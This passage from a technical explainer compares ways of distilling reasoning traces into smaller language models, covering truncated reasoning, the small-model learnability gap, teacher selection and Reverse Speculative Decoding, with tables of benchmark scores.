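The full and action-only sets contained the same 2,322 records, and reasoning made up about half of the text in the full set. The student trained without reasoning could have scored lower partly because it had fewer tokens to learn from. The number of tokens can't explain why truncated reasoning scored even lower, because those records contained more text than the actions alone. A truncated thought may stop before it gives the reason for the action. The student could then learn that its actions need not follow from its reasoning, much as the Sky-T1 students did when the steps in their training traces were out of order.

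A safer way to get short traces is to give the teacher a smaller thinking budget. When Lù and Reddy did this with Gemini 3 Pro, its success rate rose on all six training sites, for example from 64.2% to 70.6% on the site for software projects. This shows that the teacher worked well with less reasoning, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning is easier to learn from.

### Long traces and small students

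The right length may also depend on the student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems, using either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
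|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

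Students with up to 3B parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and larger students did better with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Every student made two passes over its set, so the number of updates was about equal. The long traces contained many more tokens, so it is more striking that the small students did worse with them, but the extra tokens may explain some of the large students' gains.

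The gap was smaller in a 1.5B model already specialised in mathematics, and larger in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. Li, Yue and colleagues think small students lack the subject knowledge to follow a long trace.

Looping may also explain part of the gap. The researchers tested the students with a limit of 16,000 tokens and greedy decoding, which often causes small models trained on long traces to loop. The training was also short. Kopiczko and colleagues' students scored well below those trained on fewer traces for more passes when they made only two passes, partly because many responses never finished. Random sampling and more passes might therefore narrow the gap.

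More data might also narrow the gap. Boizard and colleagues used far more prompts, and their 1.5B student gained a lot in mathematics from general traces. Their 0.5B student gained little, so long traces may still not be worth using below a certain model size.

Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone. Some of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so the 2.5-point lead over short solutions is at most weak evidence that mixing helps.

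### When a weaker model teaches better

The most accurate model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1, which scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had both models and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus generate 31,600 traces for mathematics questions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

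| Teacher | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 71.6% | 10.9% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6% | 64.8% | 14.9% | 46.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6% | 49.0% | 7.1% | 38.2% |

QwQ-32B was also the best teacher when the training questions were about code, with an average of 44.2% compared with 42.3% for R1. The teachers' datasets had the same number of examples but may have had different numbers of tokens, since models write traces of different lengths.

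QwQ-32B may suit the student because both are Qwen models and probably write in similar ways. Repeating the comparison with a student from another family would test this, but Guha and colleagues did not do so. A teacher's size alone doesn't determine how well it teaches. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14B parameters, is closer in size to the student but was by far the worst of the three teachers.

Claude 3.7 was also a weaker teacher than R1 on the 1,000 questions from s1. The student scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond after training on R1's traces, 59.6% on Gemini's and 51.5% on Claude's. These comparisons, along with the stronger results from gpt-oss than from R1, suggest that developers should test a teacher by training a student on a small sample of its traces.

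### Building traces the student finds likely

A developer can also change the traces to suit the student. Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, start from the idea that a small student learns badly from tokens it considers very unlikely. Their method, Reverse Speculative Decoding, has the teacher and the student write each trace together:

1. The teacher and the student each compute probabilities for the next token, given the question and the trace so far.
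2. The program draws a token from the teacher's probabilities.
3. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1%, the program keeps it.
4. If the student gives it less than 1%, the program discards it and draws a token from the student's probabilities.
5. The program adds the chosen token to the trace and returns to step 1, until the trace ends or reaches the length limit.

Ordinary speculative decoding saves time by having a small model propose tokens and a large one check them. Here, the large teacher proposes tokens and the small student checks them. If the teacher proposes "Thus" and the student gives it a probability of 0.4%, which is below the 1% threshold, the program rejects it and might draw "So" from the student instead. A token at the threshold adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the training loss, so the method removes almost all tokens with a higher loss.

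Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as the student and a 7B model trained on R1's traces for the s1 questions as the teacher. The two models must share a token vocabulary so that the student can score the teacher's proposals. They generated up to 16 attempts at each problem and kept a trace with the right answer. If every attempt failed, they trained the student on only the first 128 tokens of an attempt.

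| Training traces | Tokens the student gives under 1% | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 25.95% |
| R1's traces for the s1 questions | 6.70% | 20.64% |
| The 7B teacher's own traces | 2.98% | 20.34% |
| The student's own traces | 0.00% | 25.80% |
| Reverse Speculative Decoding, 10% threshold | 0.06% | 26.41% |
| Reverse Speculative Decoding, 1% threshold | 0.09% | 27.21% |
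| Reverse Speculative Decoding, 0.3% threshold | 2.02% | 24.45% |

With the 1% threshold, the program replaced only 0.64% of the teacher's tokens. The student trained on these traces scored 6.6 points higher than the one trained on R1's, but the new set came from a different teacher model and contained much less text. It had 180 full traces plus the short openings, while R1's set had 1,000 full traces.

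The 7B teacher's own traces are a closer comparison, with the same teacher and 234 solved problems, and the gap is just as large. Less training could still explain part of the gap, because Qwen3-0.6B could already reason before the experiment and a smaller set of more familiar text would disturb that skill less.

More than half of the drop in average score from training on R1's traces also came from one test, GPQA Diamond, where the student's score fell from 24.75% to 12.88%. Guessing would score 25%, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. Some students may therefore have lost the ability to finish a response, as well as some of their ability to reason.

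The improvement over the untrained student is only 1.3 points. The traces also helped only the kind of student that had taken part in writing them, so a developer would have to generate a new set for each student.

### What familiar text leaves out

Choosing the traces or steps with the lowest loss is a way to match the data to the student with less compute. The objection is that it discards the data the student would learn most from, since a low loss means the student would probably have written the same thing. SFT pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives it. The push is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.995 for one with a probability of 0.005.

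The step that solves a hard problem is often one the student would not have thought of. Selecting low-loss steps would tend to remove that step and keep the routine algebra around it. In the extreme case, the student's own traces contained no token below 1% probability, and training on them left the average almost unchanged. R1's traces also had a much lower loss than gpt-oss's in the comparison by Li, Xi and colleagues, but produced weaker students.

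A high loss doesn't guarantee useful content either. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most when students trained on long traces were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student may give a token a low probability because the idea is new or because the teacher words things differently, and the loss doesn't show which.

Reverse Speculative Decoding avoids some of this problem because it replaces single tokens and keeps the rest of the teacher's solution. If the student rejects a token, the teacher can often continue the same idea from the replacement. But if the rejected token is the first of an unfamiliar method, the trace may switch to a more familiar one. The 1% threshold scored 0.8 points higher than the stricter 10%, which fits the view that students need some surprising tokens, but a difference that small could easily be chance.
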